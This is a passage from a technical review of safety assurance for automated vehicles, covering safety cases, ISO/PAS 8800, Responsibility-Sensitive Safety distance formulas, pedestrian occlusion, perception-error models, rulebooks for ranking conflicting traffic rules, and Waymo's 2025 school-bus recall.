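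Unlike a proof, whose conclusion must be true if its assumptions are, a safety case requires somebody to judge whether the evidence is enough, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Borg and colleagues relied on tests because they considered formal methods too immature for a network with about 7.5 million parameters. Writing the argument out lets others find its weak points, such as the change from 1% to 3%. Safety cases are still used for pedestrian detectors. Feifel (2025), in a doctoral thesis on camera-based detection, treats a structured argument with verifiable evidence as a requirement for safe detection.

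SMIRK's safety case covers only the problems that machine learning introduces, according to RISE, the Swedish research institute that publishes the code. It assumes that everything else complies with ISO 26262, the standard that Salay and Czarnecki examined. RISE forbids using SMIRK in real vehicles.

Even within the ODD, the simulator leaves a lot out. Apart from moving clouds, the scenery hardly changed, and the only objects that could cause ghost braking were simple shapes, not dogs, bins or road signs. All pedestrians had the same radar signature, and all shapes shared another, so the radar data were much tidier than on a real road. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate signatures might have changed the results. The detector's limits also apply only to objects the radar has reported. If the radar misses a pedestrian, or she is still standing on the verge, SMIRK doesn't check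 the camera image.

The case therefore provides no evidence about darkness, rain, dirty lenses, groups of people, or anyone sitting or lying in the road. It also doesn't show that the network would detect real people in real daylight. Showing that would require road images and physical tests, such as those in the US pedestrian-braking standard.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and requirements on learned components

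When Borg and colleagues wrote their safety case, the car industry had no published standard specifically for machine learning. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) now partly fills this gap for production vehicles other than mopeds. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards from systems that work as designed. Uber's practice of discarding an object's history is a hazard of the second kind.

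According to ISO, ISO/PAS 8800 describes properties that engineers can use to argue that an AI system poses no unreasonable risk, but it doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. It includes guidance on metrics, thresholds and deriving safety requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the recommended starting points for deriving these requirements, including the safety requirements on the AI system, a definition of its possible inputs, and weaknesses discovered during operation. If the anomaly detector kept rejecting a road worker, that would be such a weakness.

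*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) calls ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning, but finds that the existing standards together don't cover all the limitations of neural networks. ISO/PAS 8800 may change soon, since ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

Some researchers want to connect such standards to formal specifications. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that checks a learned component while it runs. Each safety goal has a formal specification, and the monitor logs whether the component satisfies it, so an assessor can use the log to trace the goal to the car's behaviour.

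Somebody still has to choose the numbers in those specifications. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for each component. The paper argues that no such division exists for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions and ask a human to take over in others. SMIRK is much simpler, but its developers didn't make this division either. They took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that it worked in their simulator.

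## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the specification of blame

Even a car with a perfect pedestrian detector could not avoid every collision, because it cannot control where other people go. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) therefore require that a car never cause an accident, rather than that it never be in one. All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), uses formulas to define when a situation is dangerous, what each road user must then do, and who is responsible if they collide.

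### Why no car can rule out every collision

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it. A car on a highway with other cars in front, behind and on both sides can't meet this standard, they argue, because if the others close in, it can't escape by steering, braking or accelerating. Engineers could forbid the car to get into that position, but it would then have to avoid every highway with more than two lanes. Pedestrians create the same problem at lower speeds. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* that someone can run into the side of a car that has already stopped.

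The law doesn't require human drivers to do the impossible either. Their duty of care to other people is a duty to take reasonable care, and they may make reasonable assumptions about what others will do. RSS is one mathematical interpretation of this duty. It starts from five rules that most drivers would accept: don't run into the car ahead, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see, and prevent an accident if you can do so without causing another.

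In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) describes the result as an assume-guarantee specification in which road users take the place of components. The car guarantees that it will follow the rules, and its safety proof assumes that everyone else follows them too.

### The safe distance

The first rule becomes a minimum distance to the car in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues work it out for the worst case that they consider reasonable. The front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car takes a moment to react, happens to be accelerating during that moment, and then brakes less hard than the front car. To stop without a collision, it needs a distance of at least

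d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero, if the result is negative. The symbols mean:

- v_r and v_f: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ: the rear car's response time
- a: the rear car's greatest possible acceleration during the response time
- b_min: the deceleration that the rear car is sure to reach when it brakes
- b_max: the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car

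The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which gives the rear car extra room.

If the obstacle is a person standing in the lane, v_f is zero and the last term disappears. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s and a possible acceleration of 2 m/s². It may cover 5.25 m and reach 11 m/s before it brakes. If it is sure to brake at 6 m/s², it needs another 10.1 m to stop, so the safe distance is 15.3 m. At 8 m/s², it needs another 7.6 m, so the safe distance is 12.8 m.

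### Dangerous situations, proper response and the proof

On a single lane, a situation is dangerous when the distance is shorter than this minimum. On a road with several lanes, a second formula gives a minimum sideways distance, and a situation is dangerous only if both distances are too short. Two cars can therefore drive side by side without danger as long as neither drifts towards the other.

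The proper response is what a road user must do once the situation is dangerous. During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that it must brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. If it is standing still and the distance is too short, it must not set off. Cars that were side by side when the danger arose must stop moving towards each other.

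For a single lane on which nobody reverses, the proof that a car never hits the one in front goes from one safe moment to the next:

1. A stationary car sets off only if the distance is safe, so every trip begins at a safe moment.
2. If the distance stays safe from then on, there is no collision, because two cars that touch have no distance between them.
3. If the distance becomes too short, the rear car starts its proper response. The formula left it enough room to react and stop, so it doesn't hit the front car.
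4. The response ends when the distance is safe again, or the car stops and waits until it is. In either case the argument starts again from step 2.

When several other cars are nearby, a car works out its proper response to each one separately and obeys the strictest limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that these responses never contradict each other. They conclude that no collisions would happen if everyone complied.

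Hasuo explains that a tool can check the formulas without predicting the future, because they refer only to current positions and speeds and the proof covers what happens next. But he notes that the five rules themselves have no formal definition. The claim that a car acts responsibly if it obeys the formulas therefore rests on an informal argument.

A car that never sets off also satisfies the formulas. In separate work on "goal-aware" RSS, Hasuo and colleagues prove that a car both avoids collisions and reaches a goal, such as a stopping place on the hard shoulder.

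### Who sets the numbers

The proof works for any parameters that let the front car brake harder than the rear car, so it doesn't help with choosing their values. If the front car brakes harder than b_max, the rear car may hit it despite following every rule. A very high b_max would prevent this, but the rear car would then have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. For two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with b_min at 6 m/s² and b_max at 8 m/s², the safe distance is 39 m. With no limit on the front car's braking, the safe distance is 95 m, and other drivers would probably move into the gap.

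The parameters determine how careful a car has to be. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them, possibly with different values for human drivers, automated cars and icy roads. Hasuo quotes an example with a response time of 0.3 s and gentler braking of 4 m/s², which gives a car travelling at 10 m/s a safe distance of 17.1 m from a person standing in front of it.

Blame also depends on the parameters. Suppose a woman steps onto a crossing against a red light, 14 m in front of a car travelling at 10 m/s. Under RSS, the car must brake for her if she enters the road at a safe distance, even though it has the right of way. With b_min at 8 m/s², the safe distance is 12.8 m, so the car is responsible if it fails to brake and hits her. With b_min at 6 m/s², the safe distance is 15.3 m, so she stepped out too close and the car isn't responsible. A manufacturer that assumes weaker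 brakes has to keep its cars further from the traffic ahead, but it escapes blame for more collisions with people who step out.

### Pedestrians in view

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply the same ideas to pedestrians, but illustrate them with examples instead of proving a separate theorem. They give each pedestrian a set of possible routes, a priority, and limits on how quickly she can speed up and stop.

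On a residential street, pedestrians have priority, and a pedestrian who is standing still may set off in any direction. If her response time is 0.5 s and she both speeds up and slows down at 2 m/s², she would move at most 50 cm before stopping. The car must therefore be able to stop outside a circle of radius 50 cm around where she was standing.

On a faster road with a pavement, cars have priority and may assume that nobody on the pavement will suddenly run out. Only this assumption allows a car to pass 1 m from a woman on the kerb, which the emergency-brake formula, with its fixed minimum distance, would forbid.

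The third example is a pedestrian running along a residential road at 10 km/h. The paper gives her stopping distance as about 15 m and forbids cars from entering her route any closer than that. But its own parameters for her lead to a stopping distance of about 5 m. If a car pulls out 10 m in front of her and she runs into it, the car is responsible under the first figure, but she is responsible under the second.

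### People hidden behind parked vehicles

Because a car can't measure its distance to a road user it can't see, RSS requires it to allow for one in every hidden place, moving at any speed, unless that situation would be "unreasonable". Whether a situation is unreasonable depends on further parameters, mainly upper limits on the speeds of hidden road users. The paper lets a self-driving car assume that a child behind a parked car won't run into its path.

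Without a limit on the child's speed, the car would have to drive very slowly. Graubohm and colleagues quote a 2018 Mobileye document that considers a hidden pedestrian who runs as fast as a human can. A car would then have to stay below 1 m/s even when passing the parked vehicles at a distance of 5 m, which Mobileye rejects as too defensive.

The same document gives two conditions under which a car is not responsible for hitting someone who emerges from a hidden place. The car must stop accelerating as soon as the person comes into view, and from then until the collision its average speed must be lower than the person's. A car that brakes steadily and is still moving when it hits someone has averaged more than half its initial speed, so if the person was walking at 1.6 m/s, the car must have started below 3.2 m/s (11.5 km/h) to meet the second condition. Graubohm and colleagues find this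 hard to reconcile with Mobileye's objection to defensive driving. They add that Mobileye doesn't disclose the assumptions behind the two conditions.

They also calculated how slowly a car would have to go under moderate assumptions. Somebody walks out from in front of a large parked vehicle at 1.6 m/s, and the car takes 1 s to react and brakes at 6.5 m/s². If t is the reaction time, b the deceleration and s the distance to the place where the person would step out, the car can stop in time from any speed below

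v = √(t²b² + 2bs) − tb

This gives 20 km/h at a distance of 8 m, but only about 3 km/h at 1 m. The limit ends once the person could no longer get in front of the car before it had passed. In a simulation, Graubohm and colleagues had a car pass three parked recreational vehicles in a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit and a gap of only 32.5 cm:

| | Hidden people ignored | Moderate assumptions | Extreme assumptions |
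|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest calculated speed limit | None | 1.7 km/h | 0.02 km/h |
| Average speed while passing | 30 km/h | 10 km/h | 2 km/h |
| Time for the whole stretch | 16.8 s | 29.1 s | 76.0 s |

The extreme assumptions combine a very slow reaction, black ice and a sprinting pedestrian. But the moderate ones don't prevent every collision, since even young children can run at 10 km/h and somebody might jump out of one of the parked vehicles. The example street is deliberately difficult. With a wider gap, or with low cars that a roof sensor can see over, the car would have to slow down much less.

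Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, argue that treating every parked car as if it hid a child would cause permanent gridlock. Intel, Mobileye's parent company, funded their work and employed Weast. They propose that the car estimate the risk from its surroundings, as human drivers do. It could go faster in the middle of the night, slow down when children are nearby, and slow to a crawl when a ball rolls into the street. They leave the mathematics to later work. Their approach would also need data on how often children run out in each situation, including the kind in which a robotaxi hit a child in Santa Monica in 2026.

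### The case against counting miles

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider it hopeless to measure safety instead by letting cars drive a very long way and counting the accidents. They estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and think society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Their target is therefore one fatality per billion hours, which is 30 billion miles at an average of 30 mph.

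Even a perfect record over that distance would be weak evidence. A car that averages one fatal accident per billion hours has about a 37% chance of completing a billion hours without one. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below the target, a company would need about 90 billion miles without a fatal accident. It would also have to start again after every change to the planning software, because each change could introduce a new fault.

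Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that driving those miles in a simulator doesn't solve the problem. Even if a simulator correctly predicts the accident rate of one version of the software, the next version may make an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not model their reaction.

This argument depends heavily on the target, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based on airbags and aviation standards. They calculate that a comparison with human drivers takes 30 million miles, rather than the 30 billion needed for their target. Measuring injuries and minor collisions takes even fewer miles, because they are more common than deaths. RSS also needs road data, because a proof can't establish how often people move faster than the parameters assume.

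### Sensing errors

The proof concerns the planner and assumes that it has correct information about the scene. The Tempe crash shows why this assumption matters. At 45 mph, with the same response time and acceleration as before and braking of 6 m/s², the safe distance is about 47 m. Uber's car detected Elaine Herzberg at 107 m, and she was crossing the road well before it came within 47 m, so RSS would have required it to brake. But an RSS check that relied on Uber's perception software could easily have found no danger, because the software repeatedly predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

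Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this kind of error, in which the sensing system treats a dangerous situation as safe, a safety-critical miss. The reverse error, a safety-critical ghost, can make the car brake unnecessarily. Like perception contracts, these definitions ignore errors that don't affect safety. They also cover small errors that matter, such as an error of 5 m at a distance of 150 m, which is only about 3% but can make a vehicle stopped on the roadside appear to be in the car's lane.

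To avoid testing perception for a billion hours, they propose three separate sensing systems that use different technologies and vote on whether a situation is dangerous. Suppose each system has a probability p of a safety-critical miss in any hour, and the same probability of a ghost. The probability that at least two systems make the same kind of error together is then at most

6 c p²

where c is 1 if the systems fail independently and larger if they tend to fail together. If p is one in 100,000 and c is 1, the result is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. A company could then test each system separately on something like 100,000 hours of recordings.

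The weak point is c, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't measure. They argue that different sensors fail in different ways. In fog, for example, a camera may miss an object while lidar reports one that isn't there. Even if c were 1,000, making the error rate 600 times the target, joint errors would occur only about once in 1.7 million hours, so 100,000 hours of recordings would probably contain none.

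*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) found no practical demonstration of these two error definitions on real data. It also describes a fix, *PURSS* (2020), in which Salay and colleagues adapt RSS to uncertain perception. Perception supplies a set of possible scenes, rather than a single description, and the set contains the true scene with a stated confidence. The car may then take only actions that are safe under RSS in every scene in the set.

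In the review's example, perception places a pedestrian between 29 and 31 m ahead with 95% confidence. If she is standing still, the car has to behave as if she were 29 m away. With a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of up to 2 m/s² and braking of 6 m/s², it may drive at up to 54 km/h, instead of the 56 km/h that 31 m would allow.

The confidence in the set of scenes is also a lower bound on the probability that the car's action is safe. But 95% is far from one error in a billion hours, and greater confidence requires a larger set, which makes the car drive more slowly. The stated confidence also has to be accurate. A range of distances for one pedestrian doesn't protect another whom perception has missed, so the set would have to include scenes with an extra person.

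Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, set a limit on the probability that the car needs more room than it has allowed. Li, Wu and colleagues, in *Perceptual Risk-Aware Adaptive Responsibility Sensitive Safety for Autonomous Driving*, object that RSS ignores perception risk and uses fixed parameters. They propose a version that accounts for this risk and adapts its parameters to the situation.

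### Friction, slope and a collision the formula misses

A self-driving car can't predict exactly how well it will brake. Koopman and colleagues list factors that affect braking: worn or wet brakes, tyre condition, ice, slopes, and bends, where steering uses some of the tyres' grip. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² on level ground manages only about 5 m/s² on a 10% downhill slope. At 10 m/s, its safe distance from a stationary person therefore rises from 15.3 m to about 17 m. On ice that allows only 1 m/s², the safe distance is about 66 m.

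Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). In one row of their results, they put no upper limit on the front car's braking. It might therefore stop instantly, which makes these figures the safe distances to a stationary person as well:

| Braking that the rear car is sure to reach (1 g = 9.8 m/s²) | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| 0.05 g | 727 m |
| 0.1 g | 370 m |
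| 0.3 g | 132 m |
| 0.6 g | 72 m |
| 1 g | 49 m |

A car that always allowed for the worst case would have to keep 727 m clear even on a dry summer day. Koopman and colleagues therefore suggest splitting the operational design domain (ODD) into many small parts called micro-ODDs. One might cover flat, dry roads and another icy hills, each with its own limits and proof. The car would switch between them as conditions changed, for example before a bridge in near-freezing weather.

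The proof for each part then holds only if the car has chosen the right part. Koopman and colleagues admit that this may look like moving the uncertainty around, but they argue that it keeps the proofs intact and limits the uncertainty to a single question that engineers can study separately. A wrong choice could still endanger a pedestrian, because if the car mistakes ice for dry road, the proof it relies on doesn't apply.

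They also found collisions that the original formula misses. Suppose a car at 20 m/s is 11 m behind one at 14 m/s, the front car brakes at 4 m/s², and the rear car reacts after half a second and brakes at 8 m/s². If the rear car doesn't accelerate before it brakes, the formula requires a gap of 10.5 m, because it compares only where the two cars would stop. But the rear car hits the front car while both are still moving, and it would need a gap of 11.5 m to avoid this.

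The original proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. Hasuo states the same assumption explicitly and calls it crucial. Koopman and colleagues add a second calculation, for the moment when the two cars reach the same speed, and use the larger of the two distances. The gap in the formula doesn't affect a person who is standing still, because the car is closest to them when it stops.

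### Blame and risk

Graubohm and colleagues object that RSS mainly serves to exclude responsibility, which is different from showing that a car poses no unreasonable risk. Suppose two cars approach a crossing with a green light, one at 30 km/h and the other at 50 km/h, and a man steps out 11 m ahead. With a response time of half a second and braking of 6 m/s², the slower car stops a metre short of him, while the faster one hits him at about 43 km/h. Under RSS, neither car would be responsible for hitting him, because he stepped out inside the safe distance of both, but a regulator who wanted fewer injuries would still prefer the slower car.

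Sometimes nobody in a collision is responsible for it. In one of the paper's examples, a driver swerves around a stationary vehicle at the last moment, and the driver behind, who could not see the stationary vehicle, hits it. The driver behind was entitled to assume that the driver ahead was keeping a safe distance. The driver who swerved broke the rules but wasn't in the collision.

The fifth rule answers part of the objection. Even if somebody else fails to respond properly, the car must prevent a collision when it can brake or steer away without breaking the rules towards anyone else. But this duty begins only once the situation is dangerous, so it doesn't make the faster car slow down before the crossing. Hasuo accepts that RSS won't eliminate accidents, but considers it useful because clear limits on liability would remove an obstacle for companies that want to deploy automated cars.

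Regulators could reduce the risk by choosing stricter parameters, including lower speeds near crossings and parked vehicles. IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers the assumptions that safety models make about other road users. Before it was published, Hasuo described the work on it as a notable attempt to bring RSS into standards. Graubohm and colleagues cite the standard for the importance of such assumptions, but a year after it came out they found little official guidance on how fast an automated car should pass a hidden area.

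Graubohm and colleagues also criticise a 2022 European Union regulation that requires an automated car to slow by at least 20 km/h before any collision with a pedestrian who crosses from a hidden place. They think this is physically impossible in some cases. A car travelling at 50 km/h with a response time of half a second covers 7 m before it begins to brake, so it can't slow down for a child who steps out 5 m ahead. It could meet the requirement only by slowing down before anyone appeared. They want the public to help decide how much cars should slow down as a precaution and which collisions to accept, because they don't think developers should decide this alone.

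## Rulebooks, traffic law and the ranking of conflicting rules

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is about collisions, but a car also has to obey speed limits, lane markings and signals, and these rules sometimes conflict with avoiding pedestrians. If a child runs into the road and the car can't stop in time, crossing a solid line into an empty lane may save her. Engineers who forbid both hitting the child and crossing the line therefore have to specify which rule takes priority.

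### Scores and priorities

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) proposed the rulebook, a format for ranking conflicting rules. Censi and colleagues worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by Aptiv, and used rulebooks in its cars, though their published examples are simplified.

A rule in a rulebook is a function r that gives every possible outcome x a non-negative number r(x). An outcome includes the movements of everyone in the scene, not just the car's. Zero means that the outcome complies with the rule, and a higher number means a worse violation. A rulebook is therefore a quantitative specification, but unlike robustness values in signal temporal logic (STL), its scores don't improve with extra margin. A rule that requires 2 m of clearance scores 0 whether the car passes at 3 m or at 30 m.

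Censi and colleagues pay particular attention to what a rule should ask for once the car has to break it. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, they consider a plain yes or no, the time spent above the limit, and that time multiplied by the greatest excess speed. Two invented drives show how much the choice matters:

| Drive | Limit broken? | Time above limit | Time × greatest excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h for 60 s | Yes (1) | 60 | 300 |
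| 90 km/h for 10 s | Yes (1) | 10 | 450 |

The drives score the same on the yes-or-no measure. The burst at 90 km/h ranks better by time alone, but the longer drive at 50 km/h ranks better by the product. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still slows down as much as possible.

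A rulebook also ranks its rules by priority. The ranking is a pre-order, which means that two rules can have equal rank and that some pairs can have no ranking at all. An outcome x is at least as good as an outcome y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x does worse, x does better on a more important rule. If neither outcome is at least as good as the other, the rulebook leaves the choice open. Censi and colleagues don't exclude any outcome, because a car whose options are all terrible still has to choose the least terrible one.

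### A woman, a solid line and a cyclist

Suppose a woman steps out from behind a van, too close for the car to stop. The oncoming lane is empty but lies across a solid line, and a cyclist has stopped at the kerb on the right. The car can do one of the following:

| Option | People hit | Energy transferred | Time across the line | Hardest braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane and touch the woman at 2 m/s | 1 | 140 J | 0 s | 8 m/s² |
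| Cross the line and touch nobody | 0 | 0 J | 1.5 s | 3 m/s² |
| Swerve right and hit the cyclist at 6 m/s | 1 | 1,260 J | 0 s | 4 m/s² |

The energies assume that a person of 70 kg ends up moving as fast as the car. The rulebook has one rule about people, one about the line and one about harsh braking, which always ranks lowest. The best option then depends on how the other two rules rank and on how the rule about people measures a violation:

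| Ranking | Measured by energy | Measured by number of people hit |
|---|---|---|
| People above line | Cross the line | Cross the line |
| Line above people | Brake | Swerve |
| People and line unranked | Brake or cross the line | Swerve or cross the line |

If the rule against crossing the line ranks above the rule against hitting people, the car hits somebody even though the other lane is empty. Whom it hits depends on how the rule against hitting people measures a violation. If the rule only counts the people hit, hitting the woman at 2 m/s is as bad as hitting the cyclist at 6 m/s. The rule against harsh braking then breaks the tie, and the car hits the cyclist because that option is more comfortable for the passengers.

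Energy is a better measure here, but minimising it can favour hitting a lighter person at a higher speed. A 20 kg child hit at 5 m/s receives 250 J, while a 70 kg adult hit at 3 m/s receives 315 J, so a rulebook that minimises energy would rank hitting the child as the lesser violation. Using injury risk instead would avoid this, but it would require risk estimates for people of different ages and sizes.

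Censi and colleagues also account for blame by splitting the rule against collisions in two and ranking collisions that are the car's fault above collisions that somebody else causes. This ranking changed the path the planner chose in their example of an unavoidable collision with slowly approaching vehicles. They say that the split fully captures the idea of RSS, but Graubohm and colleagues' objection to RSS also applies to the split. Suppose the woman stepped out within the safe distance, so hitting her would not be the car's fault. If the only options were to hit her at 10 m/s or the stationary cyclist at 2 m/s, the car would hit her, with 25 times the energy.

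Censi and colleagues deliberately allow some rules to remain unranked, so that engineers and regulators can settle only the priorities they care about and fill in the rest later. They prove that engineers can rank two unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank into one score, or add a new rule below all the others and still preserve every strict preference already in the rulebook. But a new safety rule usually belongs near the top, and adding it there can reverse earlier preferences. Censi and colleagues think that national regulations, based on public debate, should ideally set the priorities between conflicting rules.

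### What each way of combining rules permits

If every rule in a rulebook has its own place in the ranking, even a tiny improvement on a higher rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 rules. The top rule requires 62.5 cm of clearance from pedestrians and cyclists, and the next requires the same clearance from vehicles. Suppose a car can pass a pedestrian at 60 cm without touching anything, or at 62 cm by crashing into another car. If the ranking is strict and violations are measured by missing clearance, the car should crash, because that reduces the violation of the top rule from 2.5 cm to 0.5 cm.

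The catalogue also shows that a rule at the top of the ranking can fail if its measure is flawed. It defines clearance as the shortest "corner-to-corner distance". Taken literally, this lets a car comply with the rule while hitting a pedestrian with the middle of its bumper. If the car is 1.9 m wide and the box around the pedestrian is 0.5 m wide, the nearest corners are 70 cm apart at the moment of contact.

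A weighted sum avoids the abrupt changes of a strict ranking by giving every violation a numerical penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1 point per joule of collision energy and 100 points per second across the line, ignoring harsh braking. Touching the woman then adds 140 points and crossing the line adds 150, so the car would touch her to avoid 1.5 seconds on the wrong side of an empty road. At 10 points per joule it would cross the line instead, but if getting past took 15 seconds it would still choose to touch her, because whatever the weights, a long enough infraction outweighs a light collision.

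A pass-or-fail STL formula that forbids both contact and line-crossing is false for all three options. It also treats touching the woman at 2 m/s the same as hitting her at full speed, so it gives no reason to brake when a collision is unavoidable. STL's robustness value does measure how severe a violation is, but it takes only the lowest of the scores for the two requirements, even if they are in different units.

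Engineers can express all of these methods as rulebooks. A pass-or-fail formula becomes a rule whose only scores are 0 and 1, and a weighted sum becomes a single rule. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that rulebooks generalise both planning with temporal logic and control by optimisation when outcomes are deterministic.

The comparison is harder when outcomes are uncertain. If swerving has a one in ten chance of hitting the cyclist at 6 m/s and otherwise harms nobody, it transfers 126 J on average. Braking and touching the woman transfers 140 J, so a car would swerve to minimise the average but brake to minimise the worst case. The 2026 paper on risk-aware rulebooks and a later one, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), extend the format to uncertain outcomes, though somebody still has to decide how much weight to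 give an unlikely but serious injury.

Priorities may also need to change with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, groups its rules so that an engineer can reorder whole groups instead of single rules. For example, an ambulance on duty may rank making progress above keeping to its side of the road, and a car with weakened brakes must keep a greater distance from everyone. The benchmark also includes a method for adjusting the ranking until it matches people's stated preferences. But a car with changeable priorities may apply the wrong ranking if it doesn't recognise which situation it is in.

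### A crosswalk rule in temporal logic

Traffic law supplies many of the rules that a rulebook has to rank, but legislators wrote it for people. Take the common rule that a driver must yield to a pedestrian who is crossing at a crosswalk. One possible translation into temporal logic is

G ∀p [ Crossing(p) ∧ CanStop ⇒ ( ¬OnCrosswalk U Clear(p) ) ]

The new symbols are ¬ for "not" and U for "until". Whenever somebody is crossing and the car can still stop short of the crosswalk, the car must stay off the crosswalk until that person is clear of it. To evaluate the formula, an engineer has to settle several questions that the sentence leaves to the driver's judgement:

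| Words in the rule | What somebody has to decide |
|---|---|
| "pedestrian" | Does a man pushing a bicycle count? |
| "is crossing" | Does crossing begin with a foot on the road, or while she waits at the kerb? |
| "crosswalk" | Does it need painted lines? |
| "yield" | Must the car wait until she has left the road, or only its own lane? |
| Not mentioned | How hard must the car be willing to brake? |

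The last decision can determine whether the rule applies at all. A car at 50 km/h with a reaction time of half a second stops in 21 m if it brakes at 7 m/s², but needs 39 m at a comfortable 3 m/s². Suppose a woman steps onto the crosswalk when the car is 30 m away. The rule requires the car to stop for her if CanStop assumes hard braking, but not if it assumes comfortable braking.

In that case, braking even makes it harder to comply with the formula. A car that keeps going at 50 km/h never becomes able to stop comfortably, so it complies even if it hits her, whereas a car that brakes hard soon becomes slow enough to stop comfortably and must then yield. A rulebook can fix this with a separate rule about harm to people, which applies whether or not the car could have stopped.

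Engineers also have to choose what "until" means. In most temporal logics, "A until B" is true only if B eventually happens. If a recording ends while the woman is still crossing, the formula is false even though the car has waited properly. Engineers who notice this problem can use a weaker version of "until" that doesn't require B to happen.

A car can also comply at every moment until a violation becomes unavoidable. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a car overtaking a long truck on a two-lane road as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. A planner that looks only a short way ahead detects no violation until the car is close to the sign and no longer has room to return to the right-hand lane. The paper's remedy is for the planner to react as soon as the sign comes within sensor range. The crosswalk formula has the same weakness,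 because it allows a car to approach a crosswalk so fast that it can't stop for anyone who steps out.

Many traffic rules also have exceptions. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a system by Manas and Paschke in which the base rule forbids crossing a solid line, and an added layer permits crossing it to pass a stalled vehicle, "if done with caution". A monitor can then distinguish a justified crossing from an unjustified one, but only if "caution" is defined.

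An exception has a different effect from a higher-ranking rule. If the law makes an exception for avoiding pedestrians, crossing the line in the scene with the woman is legal and scores 0. If the rulebook has no exception and only ranks avoiding pedestrians higher, crossing the line is still a violation. This matters when somebody has to pay a fine, so *Mind the Gaps* (2025), which translates parts of the UK's Highway Code into logic, treats the violation, any excuse for it and the penalty as separate questions. It points out that human drivers may weigh a fine against the time they save, whereas an automated car has no driver who is responsible for deciding to break a rule.

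### Stopped school buses

In the United States, all 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. This rule is much easier to formalise than the crosswalk rule. The bus announces when the rule applies, and the car doesn't have to judge whether anyone is about to cross:

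G [ bus signals active ⇒ car does not pass the bus ]

Human drivers often break the school bus rule. The school district in Austin, Texas, has reported thousands of violations in a single school year, and the trade magazine School Bus Fleet reports that officials attribute the vast majority to human drivers. These counts don't show whether people or robotaxis break the rule at a higher rate, because people drive far more of the cars that meet a school bus.

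NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025 that led to the federal investigation of Waymo. A Waymo car with nobody at the wheel came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of a stopped bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its whole left side. On the way it passed close to students getting off. NHTSA had only this report when it opened the investigation, but it thought earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

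Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted on 10 December. Its cars had a rule to stay stopped for a school bus and another not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. When a car was waiting for a bus, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way. Waymo doesn't describe its software as a rulebook, but in those terms the software wrongly ranked the rule about priority vehicles above the rule to stay stopped.

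The cars already had the feature that made them clear the way, but the problem appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025. That release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, and the new predictions led it to classify the car as blocking a bus. The wrong priority had caused no such incidents while the two rules didn't conflict, so road tests of the earlier version could easily have missed it. Checking the ranking itself could have revealed the error, if somebody had asked which rule should take priority at a stopped bus.

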